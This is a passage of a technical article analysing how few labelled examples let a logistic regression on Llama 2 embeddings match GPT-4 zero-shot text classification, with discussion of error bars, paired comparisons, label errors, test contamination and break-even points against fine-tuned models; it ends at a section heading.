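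It is still surprising that a few dozen labels are enough. Buckmann and Hill count how many of the 4,096 numbers in the embedding would separate two classes perfectly by luck. With $n$ examples of each class, the expected count is $4096\times 2(n!)^2/(2n)!$, which is above one for up to seven examples per class. A regression could easily fit one of these chance separations. In practice the numbers are correlated. With the question wrapped round the sentence, ten directions account for 58% to 79% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the dataset, so the regression has far fewer than 4,096 separate things to learn about. Without the question, ten directions account for only 24% to 50%, and accuracy is lower in most datasets too.

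### Learning curves on 17 tasks

The tasks range from film reviews and YouTube comments to legal questions from the public, and each has two to four classes. After Buckmann and Hill trimmed the larger collections, the datasets contained between 639 and 4,838 texts. For two-class tasks they kept equal numbers of each class, so guessing scores 50%.

Their first experiment produces learning curves. They set aside a random 20% of a dataset as the test set, drew training samples of growing size from the other 80%, and scored the regression on the test set each time. They did this 50 times with fresh draws and averaged the scores. GPT-4 answered zero-shot.

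| Training labels | 10 | 30 | 100 | 250 | 400 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 17 tasks | 69% | 75% | 80% | 82% | 83% | 77% |
| Clickbait headlines | 86% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 72% |
| Central bank statements | 46% | 53% | 58% | 62% | 63% | 67% |

Llama 2's own answers averaged 62%, far behind GPT-4. With 100 labels, the logistic regression on Llama 2's embeddings scored 3 points higher than GPT-4.

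The average conceals large differences between tasks. On clickbait detection, a regression trained on only ten labelled headlines beat GPT-4 by 14 points. This is probably because "clickbait" has no settled meaning, and the regression could learn the annotators' definition from the examples while GPT-4 had to guess it. The central banking task was to classify statements from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee as leaning towards higher interest rates, lower ones or neither. The annotators had studied finance and followed a detailed guide covering eight topics, from energy prices to the money supply. Even with 400 labels, the regression scored 4 points below GPT-4.

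The regression's 3-point average lead at 100 labels comes from a few such lopsided tasks. GPT-4 was ahead in 11 of the 17 tasks, mostly by 3 points or less, but the regression led by 25 points on clickbait and by 30 on tweets about atheism, where GPT-4 was right only 47% of the time. Without those two tasks, GPT-4 would lead by about half a point on average. At 400 labels the regression's lead was spread across more tasks. It was ahead in ten, level in three and behind in four, although three of its leads were 2 points or less.

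Buckmann and Hill conclude from the curves that in most datasets 60 to 75 labels per class are enough to beat GPT-4. This was true of nine of the 17 tasks. The labelling budget also depends on the number of classes, since 67 labels per class in a three-class task is about 200 labels. Of the other eight tasks, two needed 125 labels per class, one needed 100 in each of four classes, one needed 250, and in four the regression never caught up with GPT-4.

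Several checks suggest that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of settings. With 100 labels, the regression averaged 79% with both a larger Llama 2 and a smaller, newer model called Zephyr 3B, although the models' own answers averaged 66% and 63%. It did worse with two models built specifically to produce embeddings, averaging 75% and 73%. On the two datasets where Buckmann and Hill varied the question, the complete versions gave accuracies within about 5 points of each other. Cutting the question down to almost nothing lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points when training samples were small.

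### The error bar on a mean of 50 runs

The learning curves have error bars of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. These bars show how precisely the 50 runs estimate the average score. They are much narrower than the spread of scores individual users would get, and a reader can easily mistake them for that spread.

Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, distinguishes the two measures with a medical example. A researcher measures blood sugar in 36 people and finds an average of 106 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 30. About 95% of people have a value between 46 and 166. The population average probably lies between 96 and 116. This range is one-sixth as wide because the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 36. A patient who wants to know whether 150 is unusual needs the wider range. *Common misconceptions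 about data analysis and statistics*, written for pharmacologists, also describes people confusing the two measures, and points out that with large samples the standard error becomes tiny however much the data vary.

A charity that labels 100 messages gets the equivalent of one run. With 50 runs, the error bar on the average is the spread of the runs divided by about seven. With 5,000 runs it would be ten times narrower, but the charity's own result would be just as uncertain.

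On the ironic-tweets task, the regression averaged 82% with 100 training labels, on test sets of about 505 tweets. The binomial standard error of one such score is 1.7 points. If random variation in the training sample contributes a standard deviation of 2 points, an invented but plausible figure, the combined standard deviation from run to run is 2.6 points, and the error bar on the mean of 50 runs is 0.7 points either side. A user with only 100 labelled tweets also has to test on those 100, which raises the binomial standard error to 3.8 points. That user's score would fall within about 8.5 points of the average 95% of the time, a margin almost 12 times as wide as the error bar.

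Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, write the two sources of luck as a formula. If $g$ is the classifier that comes out of training and $R(g)$ its score on a test set, then

$$\operatorname{Var}[R(g)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g\big[\operatorname{Var}[R(g)\mid g]\big]}_{\text{test noise}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_g\big[\mathbb{E}[R(g)\mid g]\big]}_{\text{training instability}}.$$

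The first term is the scatter of scores around a given classifier's true accuracy, averaged over the classifiers that training might produce. The second is the scatter of true accuracy across those classifiers.

The error bar on 50 runs can be too narrow even for the average, because the runs all draw on one dataset and so are not independent. Varoquaux's error bars for repeated splits were too narrow for the same reason. Eve and colleagues quote an approximation that sets the correlation between two splits equal to the share of data held out, here 0.2. Under that approximation, the error bar would be about a third as wide as it should be for estimating accuracy on new text.

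The approximation may be too pessimistic, though. It implies that repeated splitting can never be worth more than a test set five times as large, but Eve and colleagues measured gains of up to about 11 times after 20 splits on real data. So the averages in Buckmann and Hill's learning curves are probably good estimates of how the method does on a typical sample. A user who is about to label one sample also needs to know how far that sample might be from typical.

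### 250 samples at every size

Buckmann and Hill's second experiment copies that user's position. Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable “tens-of-shot” classifiers*, an earlier version of the paper, describe the case they have in mind as a single set of labelled examples that has to train the regression and also measure both it and GPT-4. For each sample size up to 400, they followed the same routine:

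1. Draw a random sample of that size from the dataset, and draw again if any class has fewer than two examples in it.
2. Estimate the regression's accuracy by cross-validation within the sample, using 20 folds, or one fold per example if there are fewer than 20.
3. Score GPT-4 on all the examples in the sample.
4. Record both accuracies and the difference between them.
5. Repeat with 250 samples, and take the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles of each of the three numbers.

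The experiment samples repeatedly from a pool, and each of the 250 samples represents one user's set of labelled examples. Both methods are tested on the same examples in every sample, so the difference between them is paired.

At small sample sizes, the regression's range is generally wider than GPT-4's. Buckmann and Hill attribute this to the additional uncertainty from estimating the model, which is the training instability in the formula above. GPT-4 with a fixed prompt has none. For a rough calculation of how the effect shrinks, suppose that the true accuracies of regressions trained on 20 labels have a standard deviation of 6 points, falling to 1.5 points at 200 labels. If average accuracies are close to those in the learning curves, and test noise and training instability are independent, the ranges are as follows.

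| Labels | Regression, 5th to 95th percentile | GPT-4, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 points either side of 72% | 15 points either side of 77% |
| 200 | 5.2 points either side of 81.5% | 4.9 points either side of 77% |

Both ranges shrink as the sample grows because a bigger sample in this design means a bigger test set. The regression also becomes more stable as its training set grows, so its range narrows faster than GPT-4's. Random splits of a fixed group of patients gave the opposite pattern because every patient added to the training set left the test set, whereas cross-validation here uses every label for both training and testing. Some of the narrowing at the largest sizes also comes from overlap between the draws, since several datasets hold well under 1,000 examples.

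At the smallest sample size, GPT-4 usually had the better average, but a single user could not have relied on seeing that, because the 5th percentile of GPT-4's lead was zero or below in all 17 datasets. As the samples grew, both the range of the difference and GPT-4's lead narrowed. Buckmann and Hill call a method the "statistical winner" when the whole range of the difference, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is in its favour. By that standard, GPT-4 won in three datasets at some point along the curve, and the regression won in seven by the end. In at least seven datasets, neither method won at any sample size up to 400 labels.

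GPT-4 won so rarely because its lead shrinks at roughly the same pace as the noise. The central banking task, where GPT-4 stayed ahead throughout, is a good test of this explanation. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 40% of the statements, which is plausible for a three-class task on which both make many errors, the formula for paired differences gives the distance from the average lead down to the 5th percentile.

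| Labels | GPT-4's average lead | Distance down to the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 points | 31 points |
| 30 | 14 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 10 points |
| 250 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 400 | 4 points | 5 points |

GPT-4's lead is smaller than the noise in every row, so it would never count as a winner on this estimate, even though it is the better classifier at every size. If only 30% of the statements were discordant, its lead would barely exceed the noise at around 100 labels. Training instability, which the estimate leaves out, would put the lead back below the noise.

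On clickbait, the regression's lead grows from 14 points to 25 between 10 and 100 labels while the noise falls, and by the same kind of estimate it becomes a clear winner at around 30 labels. Collecting more labels can improve the regression but not GPT-4, so larger samples favour the regression in the count of winners. The seven-to-three tally covers samples of up to 400 labels, and the regression would probably have had fewer wins if the samples had stopped at 50.

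### The labels that check GPT-4 can train a rival

These results support the argument that if anything depends on a zero-shot model's output, the user still needs labels to show that the model classifies well. For one-off analysis, Buckmann and Hill accept the usual argument that a zero-shot model needs no labels, and they expect GPT-4 to be accurate and to take little effort.

Very few labels are needed to show that a classifier beats guessing. In a two-class task, they calculate that a user has to see at least 80% accuracy on 10 examples, or 67% on 20, which in practice means 14 right. A regulator or a manager will usually want to know more than that. Suppose GPT-4 gets 75% right in the user's sample. Using Wilson's method with a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers, Buckmann and Hill give the width of the 95% confidence interval:

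| Labelled examples | Full width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 36 points |
| 50 | 25 points |
| 100 | 18 points |
| 250 | 11 points |

With 100 labels, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 83%. Narrowing that range to 11 points takes 250 labels. In the learning curves, a regression trained on 100 labels averaged 80% across the tasks and one trained on 250 averaged 82%, compared with 77% for GPT-4. A user who collects enough labels to check GPT-4's accuracy therefore has enough to train a model that is about as accurate, and with cross-validation none of those labels has to be set aside for testing.

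Comparing two classifiers takes even more labels, because both accuracies are uncertain and one of the classifiers changes with the sample it was trained on. When the samples are too small to separate the methods, the user has no statistical reason to prefer GPT-4. Buckmann and Hill write that once the samples are large enough, the regression matches or beats GPT-4 in all but one dataset. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which GPT-4 was the statistical winner in three datasets and the learning curves showed the regression behind in four. The regression may have caught up with GPT-4 later in two of the three, or "matches" may mean "isn't significantly worse", which is a weaker claim.

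Buckmann and Hill also rely on that weaker sense elsewhere. They say two methods are in "competition" when the difference between them isn't statistically significant, and with 50 labels a method that is 10 points worse can easily meet that definition. A user who chooses the regression at that stage may lose accuracy without being able to detect it. Going by the learning curves, the loss in the central banking task would be 14 points with 30 labels.

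So the case for the regression at small sample sizes has to rest on its other advantages. The texts never leave the user's computer, the running cost is low, and nobody else can change the model. The last advantage became clear when OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 in its API on 23 October 2026 (Batista, *Fim de uma era*, 2026). Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists gpt-4-0613, whose name dates it to June 2023. An organisation that had validated that version has to validate its replacement, though it can reuse its labels. A copy of Llama 2 on the organisation's own machine still gives the same embeddings.

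Buckmann and Hill write that another advantage of the regression is that a user can see why it chose a label. They delete one word at a time from a sentence and record how much the regression's total changes. To test whether these explanations depend on the training examples, they trained models on different random samples of financial news and compared the importance each gave to every word. With 30 training examples, the scores for the important words varied little between models. The explanations agreed only moderately with one annotator's scores for 30 sentences. The rank correlation was 0.31 for single words and 0.66 when the program removed whole phrases, which keeps the remaining sentence grammatical. Buckmann and Hill also write that the regression matches GPT-4's accuracy on this task with ten labels per class, but on their learning curve its accuracy with that many labels (30 across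 three classes) is 77%, 5 points below GPT-4's.

Whether the argument carries over to another pair of models depends mainly on how far ahead the flagship model is once all the available labels have been used. If exactly one of the two classifiers is right on a quarter of the examples, detecting a 20-point gap with 80% power takes about 50 labels, and detecting a 4-point gap takes over 1,200. GPT-4's typical lead over a regression trained on 100 labels was 3 points or less, so in most tasks a regression trained on enough labels to detect that lead would have caught up with GPT-4. If a flagship model started 20 points ahead, its lead could be detected within the first 50 labels, long before most of the regressions in these experiments had stopped improving.

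The labels could also have improved GPT-4. Buckmann and Hill put labelled examples in the prompt, two to five for each class, but only with Llama 2 and on six of the tasks. The examples raised Llama 2's accuracy substantially in four of the six, and in two it consistently beat a regression trained on the same number of labels. GPT-4 answered from instructions alone throughout, so the experiments compare a method that learns from the labels with one that uses them only for scoring.

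## What the Bank of England percentile ranges show and miss

A percentile range over 250 samples shows the results 250 different users would get, but a real user has only one sample. Buckmann and Hill treated the two as the same in the 2024 version of their paper, where they wrote that their count of statistical winners corresponds to a user with a single set of labels and gave it a two-sided significance level of 0.1. The introduction to the 2025 version drops that passage, but readers could still interpret the count (three tasks for GPT-4, seven for the regression) that way. The count holds up well for most of the regression's wins and less well for GPT-4's.

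### Seeing the better model ahead and proving it

If the 5th percentile of GPT-4's lead is just above zero at some sample size, about 95% of users with that many labels would see GPT-4 ahead in their own sample. Far fewer could show that it is better, because the interval each user puts around their single observed lead can still include zero.

Buckmann and Hill don't calculate how often such an interval would exclude zero, but the calculation is short. If the lead averages $\delta$ over many samples, with standard error SE, its 5th percentile is $\delta-1.645\,\text{SE}$, which equals zero when $\delta=1.645\,\text{SE}$. A user's 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed lead, so in that case it excludes zero only when the observed lead exceeds $\delta$, which happens for about half the users. With a 95% interval, it happens for 38%.

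The next table assumes two finished classifiers with a true gap of 4 points and 20% discordant examples. It counts a tie as half.

| Labels | Users who see the better model ahead | Users whose 90% interval shows it is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% | 16% |
| 100 | 82% | 23% |
| 200 | 90% | 35% |
| 340 | 95% | 50% |
| 770 | 99% | 80% |

Which column matters depends on the decision. If two methods cost the same, a user only has to pick one, and the better one will score higher on 100 labels about four times in five. A user who has to justify the choice to a regulator needs the last column.

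Buckmann and Hill blur this distinction when they write that GPT-4's better average at the smallest sample size "cannot be observed in practice" because the 5th percentile is at or below zero. On the central banking task at 10 labels, the earlier estimate put GPT-4's lead at 21 points and the 5th percentile 31 points below that. GPT-4 would fail their test for a statistical winner, but almost nine users in ten would see it ahead.

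A stricter standard could strengthen the paper's main argument on tasks where the regression is still improving. If GPT-4's users need 770 labels instead of 340 to show that it is more accurate than the regression, the regression can train on the extra 430. This doesn't apply to tasks where the regression's accuracy levels off below GPT-4's.

### Samples from a small pool

Buckmann and Hill drew their samples from fixed pools of labelled text, and 10 of the 17 pools hold fewer than 900 examples. The smallest, a set of news headlines about gold, holds 639. Two random samples of 400 from that pool share about 250 headlines, so their scores differ less than scores from two users who each labelled 400 new headlines.

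If the sampling was without replacement, which Buckmann and Hill don't state, the range for a fixed model like GPT-4 is too narrow by a known factor. With $N$ examples in the pool and $n$ in each sample, the range is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

times its proper width. The table shows how much narrower that makes it.

| Task | Pool | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold headlines | 639 | 8% | 17% | 39% |
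| Clickbait | 800 | 6% | 13% | 29% |
| Film reviews | 2,000 | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Financial phrases | 4,838 | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The regression's range shrinks for a second reason, because overlapping training samples produce similar classifiers.

Sampling with replacement would avoid this narrowing but would inflate the regression's measured accuracy, which is a worse problem. In a sample of 400 from 639 headlines, nearly half the entries would have a duplicate, so cross-validation would often test the regression on a headline it had trained on.

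The narrower range is correct for someone who cares only about the dataset itself. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) deliberately use the same factor in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* because they checked 160 examples from each of four test sets to find out how many labels were wrong in those sets. A bank that will classify next year's headlines needs the wider range.

### Winners by chance

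A pool is itself a sample, and its examples may happen to suit one method. If two methods are equally accurate on all headlines about gold, one will still usually lead slightly by luck in a pool of 639. At 400 labels, the range is narrowed so much that this lead would make one method a statistical winner in about one pool in five. The rate is one in ten for a pool of 800 and practically zero for a pool of 4,838.

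Comparing methods at several sample sizes makes a win by chance more likely. Buckmann and Hill count GPT-4 as a winner if the range excludes zero "at any point of the learning curve". With 250 samples, the estimated 5th percentile is uncertain by about 0.13 standard errors. If a method leads by 1.5 standard errors, just under the required 1.645, its estimated 5th percentile is above zero about 14% of the time. If the lead stays at 1.5 standard errors over six sample sizes, and the samples at each size are independent, the chance of at least one win is about 60%. GPT-4's lead probably stays roughly constant in standard errors, because the lead and the noise shrink at a similar pace as the samples grow. One or more of its three wins could therefore come from a lead just under the threshold.

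This rule favours GPT-4, the method Buckmann and Hill argue against, because they count the regression's wins at the end of the curve. This makes the three-to-seven comparison conservative, but it also makes the count of three weak evidence of how many tasks GPT-4 really wins.

Most of the regression's wins are safe. On the learning curves, it leads by 6 points or more at 400 labels on six tasks: clickbait, gold headlines, irony, legal questions about money, and tweets about abortion and atheism. The smallest of these leads is on the money questions, where the regression is right 83% of the time and GPT-4 77%. Even if the two methods never failed on the same question, the 5th percentile in fresh samples would be only 5.2 points below the average lead, so the win doesn't depend on the small pool. The seventh win is fragile because the lead on every other task is 3 points or less. At 400 labels,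 the 5th percentile of a 3-point lead stays above zero only if exactly one method is right on fewer than about 13% of examples, which is unlikely when both accuracies are near 70%.

A single user faces the same problem when adding labels in batches. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, and a user checks the 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy after every 40 labels, up to 200. If the user stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, they will declare a false winner about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Fixing the sample size in advance avoids this, as does using 98.4% intervals for all five checks.

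### All but one, or all but four

On the learning curves, the regression eventually beats GPT-4 in all but four datasets, but Buckmann and Hill write that with enough labels it "equals or betters" GPT-4 in all but one. The four exceptions are the central bank statements, where the regression is 4 points behind at 400 labels, the legal questions about crime (5 points), the tweets about feminism (3 points) and the film reviews (1 point).

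Both summaries can be right if "equals" means that neither method is statistically better. On the crime questions, GPT-4 is wrong 10% of the time and the regression 15%, so exactly one method is right on at most 25% of the questions. With 400 fresh labels, the 5th percentile of GPT-4's lead would then be at most 4.1 points below its 5-point average, and therefore above zero. For the same to hold on the other three tasks, the share of questions that only one method gets right would have to be below 24% for the central bank statements, 13% for the feminism tweets and 1.5% for the film reviews. The first two shares are implausibly low given how many mistakes both methods make, and the third would require almost identical answers. The crime questions are therefore probably the single exception, although Buckmann and Hill don't name it.

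The other three deficits may still matter, even though a user with 400 labels probably couldn't detect them. A four-point deficit over the 2,480 central bank statements means about 100 extra mistakes. The 2025 abstract's summary, that the regression "often matches or exceeds" the large model, is safer than either of the other two. The 2024 abstract used "equals (and usually betters)".

### Wrong labels

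Resampling redraws examples that someone has already labelled and a model has already classified. If the labels are wrong, the resamples contain the same wrong labels, and the percentile range can be narrow around the wrong accuracy.

Nahum and colleagues looked for wrong labels in four public test sets that record whether one text is consistent with another. Four language models, each with four prompts, labelled the examples again. Two of the researchers then judged every case in which the models' combined answer differed from the original label. Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them raised GPT-4's score from 73% to 83% and lowered the score of DeBERTa, a small trained classifier, from 76% to 73%.

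Random labelling mistakes couldn't have reversed the ranking. In a two-class task with a share $e$ of labels flipped at random, the true gap between two classifiers is multiplied by $1-2e$. With 13% of labels wrong, the average over the four sets, a 10-point lead would be measured as 7.4 points. A reversal requires mistakes that favour one classifier. DeBERTa had trained on uncorrected labels from the same datasets, so it may have learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

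The correction method also favoured the language models. The researchers examined only the labels that the models disagreed with, so any wrong label that the models agreed with stayed in the test set. The true reversal is probably smaller than reported. Another trained classifier, first trained on related reasoning tasks, scored 87% on both sets of labels and stayed ahead of GPT-4 on accuracy.

The Bank's financial phrases also raise the problem of ambiguous labels. The Bank's pool of 4,838 sentences is almost the same size as the version of the dataset in *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), which has 4,846. That version includes every sentence on which at least half the annotators agreed. In *FinSentLLM* (2025), GPT-4o mini scored 83% on that version and 95% on the sentences with unanimous labels. Sentences that divide annotators are also harder to classify, so questionable labels explain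 only part of the 12-point difference.

Labels can be much worse than this. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the items in two logic datasets, and correcting them raised leading language models' accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points. Those items require translating sentences into formal logic, which is much easier to get wrong than judging the tone of a headline.

Buckmann and Hill could reply that the user's labels define the task. They mention that sorting text by one person's preferences is hard to express in a prompt. If an editor wants to find what they consider clickbait, the regression should copy the editor's habits. But if the annotators were careless, copying their habits makes the regression look better than it is.

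### A prompt chosen on the test labels

Trying several prompts on the test labels and reporting the best one makes the score too high. Suppose a user scores ten prompts, all 80% accurate, on the same 200 labels and reports the highest score. If any two prompts' results have a correlation of 0.5, that score will be about 3 points too high on average, or about 6 points with 50 labels.

Bootstrapping the winning prompt's answers won't reveal that its score is inflated, because the resampled scores cluster around that score. To account for the selection, the user can choose the best prompt again in each resample and score it on the messages left out. Choosing the prompt on one set of labelled messages and testing it on another is simpler.

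For the regression, Buckmann and Hill found a spread of about 5 points between complete prompts, so picking the best of those prompts on the test labels could add roughly 5 points at most. Some of that gain would be real. They didn't report the same check for GPT-4, whose answers depend more directly on the prompt.

### Test data in the training data

Language models learn from large collections of public text, which can include the test questions and their answers. All 17 of the Bank's datasets are public. A model that has memorised a test set will score well on every resample of it.

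Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, tried to estimate the effect by comparing tasks. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, and Naive Bayes, a classifier that counts words. On Amazon reviews, which have been public for years, the language model scored 97.8% and Naive Bayes 88.2%. On tweets about financial news, which they considered much less exposed, the language model scored 73.0% and Naive Bayes 81.7%.

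The 18-point swing is too large for memorisation alone to explain. The reviews have two classes and express obvious opinions, while the tweets have three classes and their labels follow conventions that Naive Bayes could learn from its training examples. The tweets are also on a public website, so the language model could have seen them. Sada and colleagues rightly note that such exposure would have helped the language model, so it can't explain why Naive Bayes won. But the result doesn't show how much exposure contributed to the language model's score on the reviews.

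A clearer case involves models trained directly on a test set's labels. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) tested twelve methods on the 2,264 unanimous sentences in the financial phrases dataset. Two models trained on the dataset scored 99.7% and 99.9%, while the best of the others, Qwen 2.5, scored 92.1%. They attribute the near-perfect scores partly to the overlap between training and test data. The gap of nearly 8 points is probably close to the most that memorisation could add on this task, since a language model that was only pretrained on data that included the dataset wouldn't memorise every label.

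Exposure to the test sets probably strengthens the Bank's case for the regression. If GPT-4 was trained on some of them, its lead on new text would be smaller than the measured lead. Llama 2 may have been trained on them as well, but the regression uses Llama 2's embeddings, not its answers, and was fitted to the labels in the training sample.

### New kinds of cases

A percentile range describes uncertainty about cases like those in the pool. The example sentences that Buckmann and Hill print from the financial phrases dataset mention dates between 2005 and 2010, and many are about Finnish companies. A bank that trains a regression on this dataset and applies it to news in 2026 will encounter companies, products and economic conditions that weren't in the pool. Cross-validation can't measure any resulting loss of accuracy, because its training and test sentences both come from the pool.

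The best recent evidence of how large the loss can be comes from images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports a new round of labelling for ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs. When the researchers cropped the photographs to show only the object, classifiers trained on ImageNet lost up to 33% of their accuracy, apparently because they relied on the background. General models that handle both images and text lost much less. Text classifiers may lose less than 33%, but small-data methods face a similar risk, since a regression trained on 200 examples can pick up features that happen to go with a class only in those examples.

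Checking for such a change requires new labels. If the charity labels 50 recent messages every quarter and runs both its classifiers on them, it will notice a 15-point drop fairly quickly, but not a 5-point one. Refitting the regression on the new labels takes seconds. A user can't retrain GPT-4 in the same way, and can only rewrite the prompt or add examples.

### An interval for the difference from one sample

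Buckmann and Hill drew 250 samples because, as they put it, the variance that training adds to the regression's accuracy is "not estimable" from one. That agrees with the 2004 proof that no unbiased estimate exists. A user with one sample can still get a reasonable interval for the difference between a regression and a language model:

1. Fix the prompt and the regression's settings before looking at the test results.
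2. Cross-validate the regression, so that it classifies each message without having trained on it.
3. Give each message a paired score of 1, −1 or 0, as for two finished classifiers.
4. Average the scores, and put an interval around the average that allows for the shared training data.

Only the last step is difficult. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, set out 13 methods for a single classifier, and most also work with the paired scores. One of the cheapest, the corrected resampled-t method, uses many random splits. For each split, the user trains on part of the sample and records the difference in accuracy on the rest. With $K$ splits, $n$ labels in total, $n_2$ of them held out each time, and a standard deviation of $s$ across the recorded differences, the standard error is

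$$\text{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_2}{n-n_2}}.$$

The first term under the square root is the usual term for $K$ independent measurements. The second is a rough allowance for overlap between the splits, and it doesn't shrink as the user adds more splits. Suppose the language model leads by 4 points over 25 splits, each holding out 20 of 200 messages, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. The ordinary standard error is 2 points and the corrected one is 3.9. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee for the method, although earlier tests showed that it works much better than the uncorrected version.

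Nested cross-validation is another option. Bates and colleagues found that ordinary cross-validation intervals can miss the true value two to three times as often as they should. Their nested method keeps the standard error between the ordinary value and $\sqrt{K}$ times that value, where $K$ is now the number of folds. With ten folds, the interval can be up to about three times as wide as the ordinary one.

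Comparing two trained models can be harder than comparing a trained model with a fixed one. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) studied the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. Cross-validation intervals worked for a single Lasso model but were much too narrow for the difference between two with slightly different penalties. As the sample grows, the two models become nearly identical, and the variance of their difference shrinks towards zero. The squared effect of swapping one training example shrinks slightly faster than that variance, but not fast enough to offset the growing number of examples. The product of the squared effect and the number of examples therefore grows relative to the variance, roughly as the square root of the sample size, so the ordinary formula understates the real uncertainty.

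This problem probably doesn't affect the Bank's comparison. GPT-4 doesn't change with the training sample, and its answers differ from the regression's on many examples however large the sample is, so the variance of the difference doesn't approach zero. The Bank's regression also uses a ridge penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, and ridge comparisons were stable in Bayle and colleagues' simulations. The models in those simulations predicted numbers from ten variables, though, while the Bank's regression has 4,096.

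For comparisons that may be unstable, Bayle and colleagues offer a safer but wider interval, built from a 97.5% interval for each model. Its lower limit is the bottom of the first model's interval minus the top of the second's, and its upper limit is the top of the first minus the bottom of the second. The next table applies the methods to the charity's 200 messages, on which the language model scored 82% and the small classifier 78%, with 20% of the messages discordant. It treats the small classifier's answers as cross-validated.

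| Method | 95% interval for the language model's lead |
|---|---|
| 25 random splits, uncorrected | −0.1 to 8.1 points |
| Paired formula | −2.2 to 10.2 points |
| 25 random splits, corrected | −4.0 to 12.0 points |
| Two separate intervals, subtracted | −8.7 to 16.7 points |

The corrected interval is sensible to report here. With 50 splits instead of 25, the uncorrected interval would run from 1.2 to 6.8 points, and the language model would look clearly better even though the charity had labelled no new messages. The corrected interval would still include zero.

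## Small fine-tuned models against general models: break-even points

The break-even point is the number of labels a small-data method needs to match a general language model that can be used without any. It helps someone plan a labelling budget, whereas an interval for the difference between two classifiers is useful to someone who has already paid for labels.

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, made an early attempt to measure this kind of advantage in labels. They trained the same language model in two ways, with and without a written prompt around each example, and drew both learning curves. At any accuracy that both curves reach, the horizontal distance between them is the number of examples the prompt saves. If reaching accuracy $a$ takes $n_0(a)$ examples without the prompt and $n_1(a)$ with it, the average saving is

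$$\frac{1}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\int_{a_{\min}}^{a_{\max}}\big[n_0(a)-n_1(a)\big]\,da,$$

where $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the ends of the range that both curves cover. On almost all their tasks, the prompt was worth hundreds of examples.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, looked for the points where learning curves cross. They presented the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. It covers eight language models, eight tasks and four ways of getting a model to classify text:

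- Prompting is the zero-shot method.
- In-context learning puts labelled examples into the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.
- Instruction-tuning trains a general model further on the labelled examples, written out as instructions with correct answers, and then prompts it.
- Fine-tuning continues the training of a small pre-trained model on the labelled examples, with an added layer that outputs a class.

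The fine-tuned models were BERT and RoBERTa, released in 2018 and 2019, with a little over 100 million parameters each. The six general models included Llama 2, Llama 3 and one from OpenAI. Each run used a random seed to make a new split of the dataset, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and to draw a training sample of between about ten labels and the whole training portion. There were 100 runs at each training sample size for fine-tuning and 20 for the other methods, or 10 for the OpenAI model. To save computing costs, the large models classified only 1,000 test examples per run. The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

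### Two break-even points

Pecher and colleagues define two break-even points. The average break-even point is the number of labels at which the fine-tuned model's mean score overtakes the other method's. The worst-case break-even point is the number at which the fine-tuned model is still ahead after they subtract one standard deviation from its mean and add one standard deviation to the other method's. These standard deviations are across runs, whereas the error bars on the Bank of England learning curves are standard errors of the mean.

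The table gives both points for the best fine-tuned model against the best general model on each task.

| Task | Classes | Against prompting: average, worst-case | Against in-context learning: average, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST2) | 2 | 350, 900 | 9,000, 20,000 |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 2 | 350, 500 | 375, 700 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 2 | 350, 700 | 500, never |
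| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250, 6,000 | 5,000, never |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 40, 60 | 300, 800 |
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 30, 50 | 250, 600 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | 7 | 30, 40 | 50, never |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 40, 40 | 50, 100 |

"Never" means that the fine-tuned model didn't reach the break-even point even with all the training data. Instruction-tuned models were harder to overtake. Fine-tuning needed between 40 and 20,000 labels to pass them on average, and on four of the eight tasks it never reached the worst-case point.

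The paper's title puts break-even at 100 labels, but the table doesn't support that as a general budget. The eight average break-even points against prompting have a mean of 680 and a median of 195, and no task is close to 100. The title's figure probably comes from averaging the learning curves over all the tasks before finding where they cross. Large leads on topics and question types would then outweigh deficits on the other tasks, much as clickbait and atheism tweets produced most of the regression's average lead over GPT-4 in the Bank of England experiment.

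Using the best model for each task also affects the break-even points. On AG News, RoBERTa needed 300 labels to overtake in-context learning with Flan-T5, the smallest general model, but only 100 to overtake the medium-sized ones and 50 to overtake the largest. A user who picked the largest general model would have faced a much lower break-even point than the table gives. The user would have needed labels to find out that Flan-T5 was the best choice.

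### What one standard deviation either side guarantees

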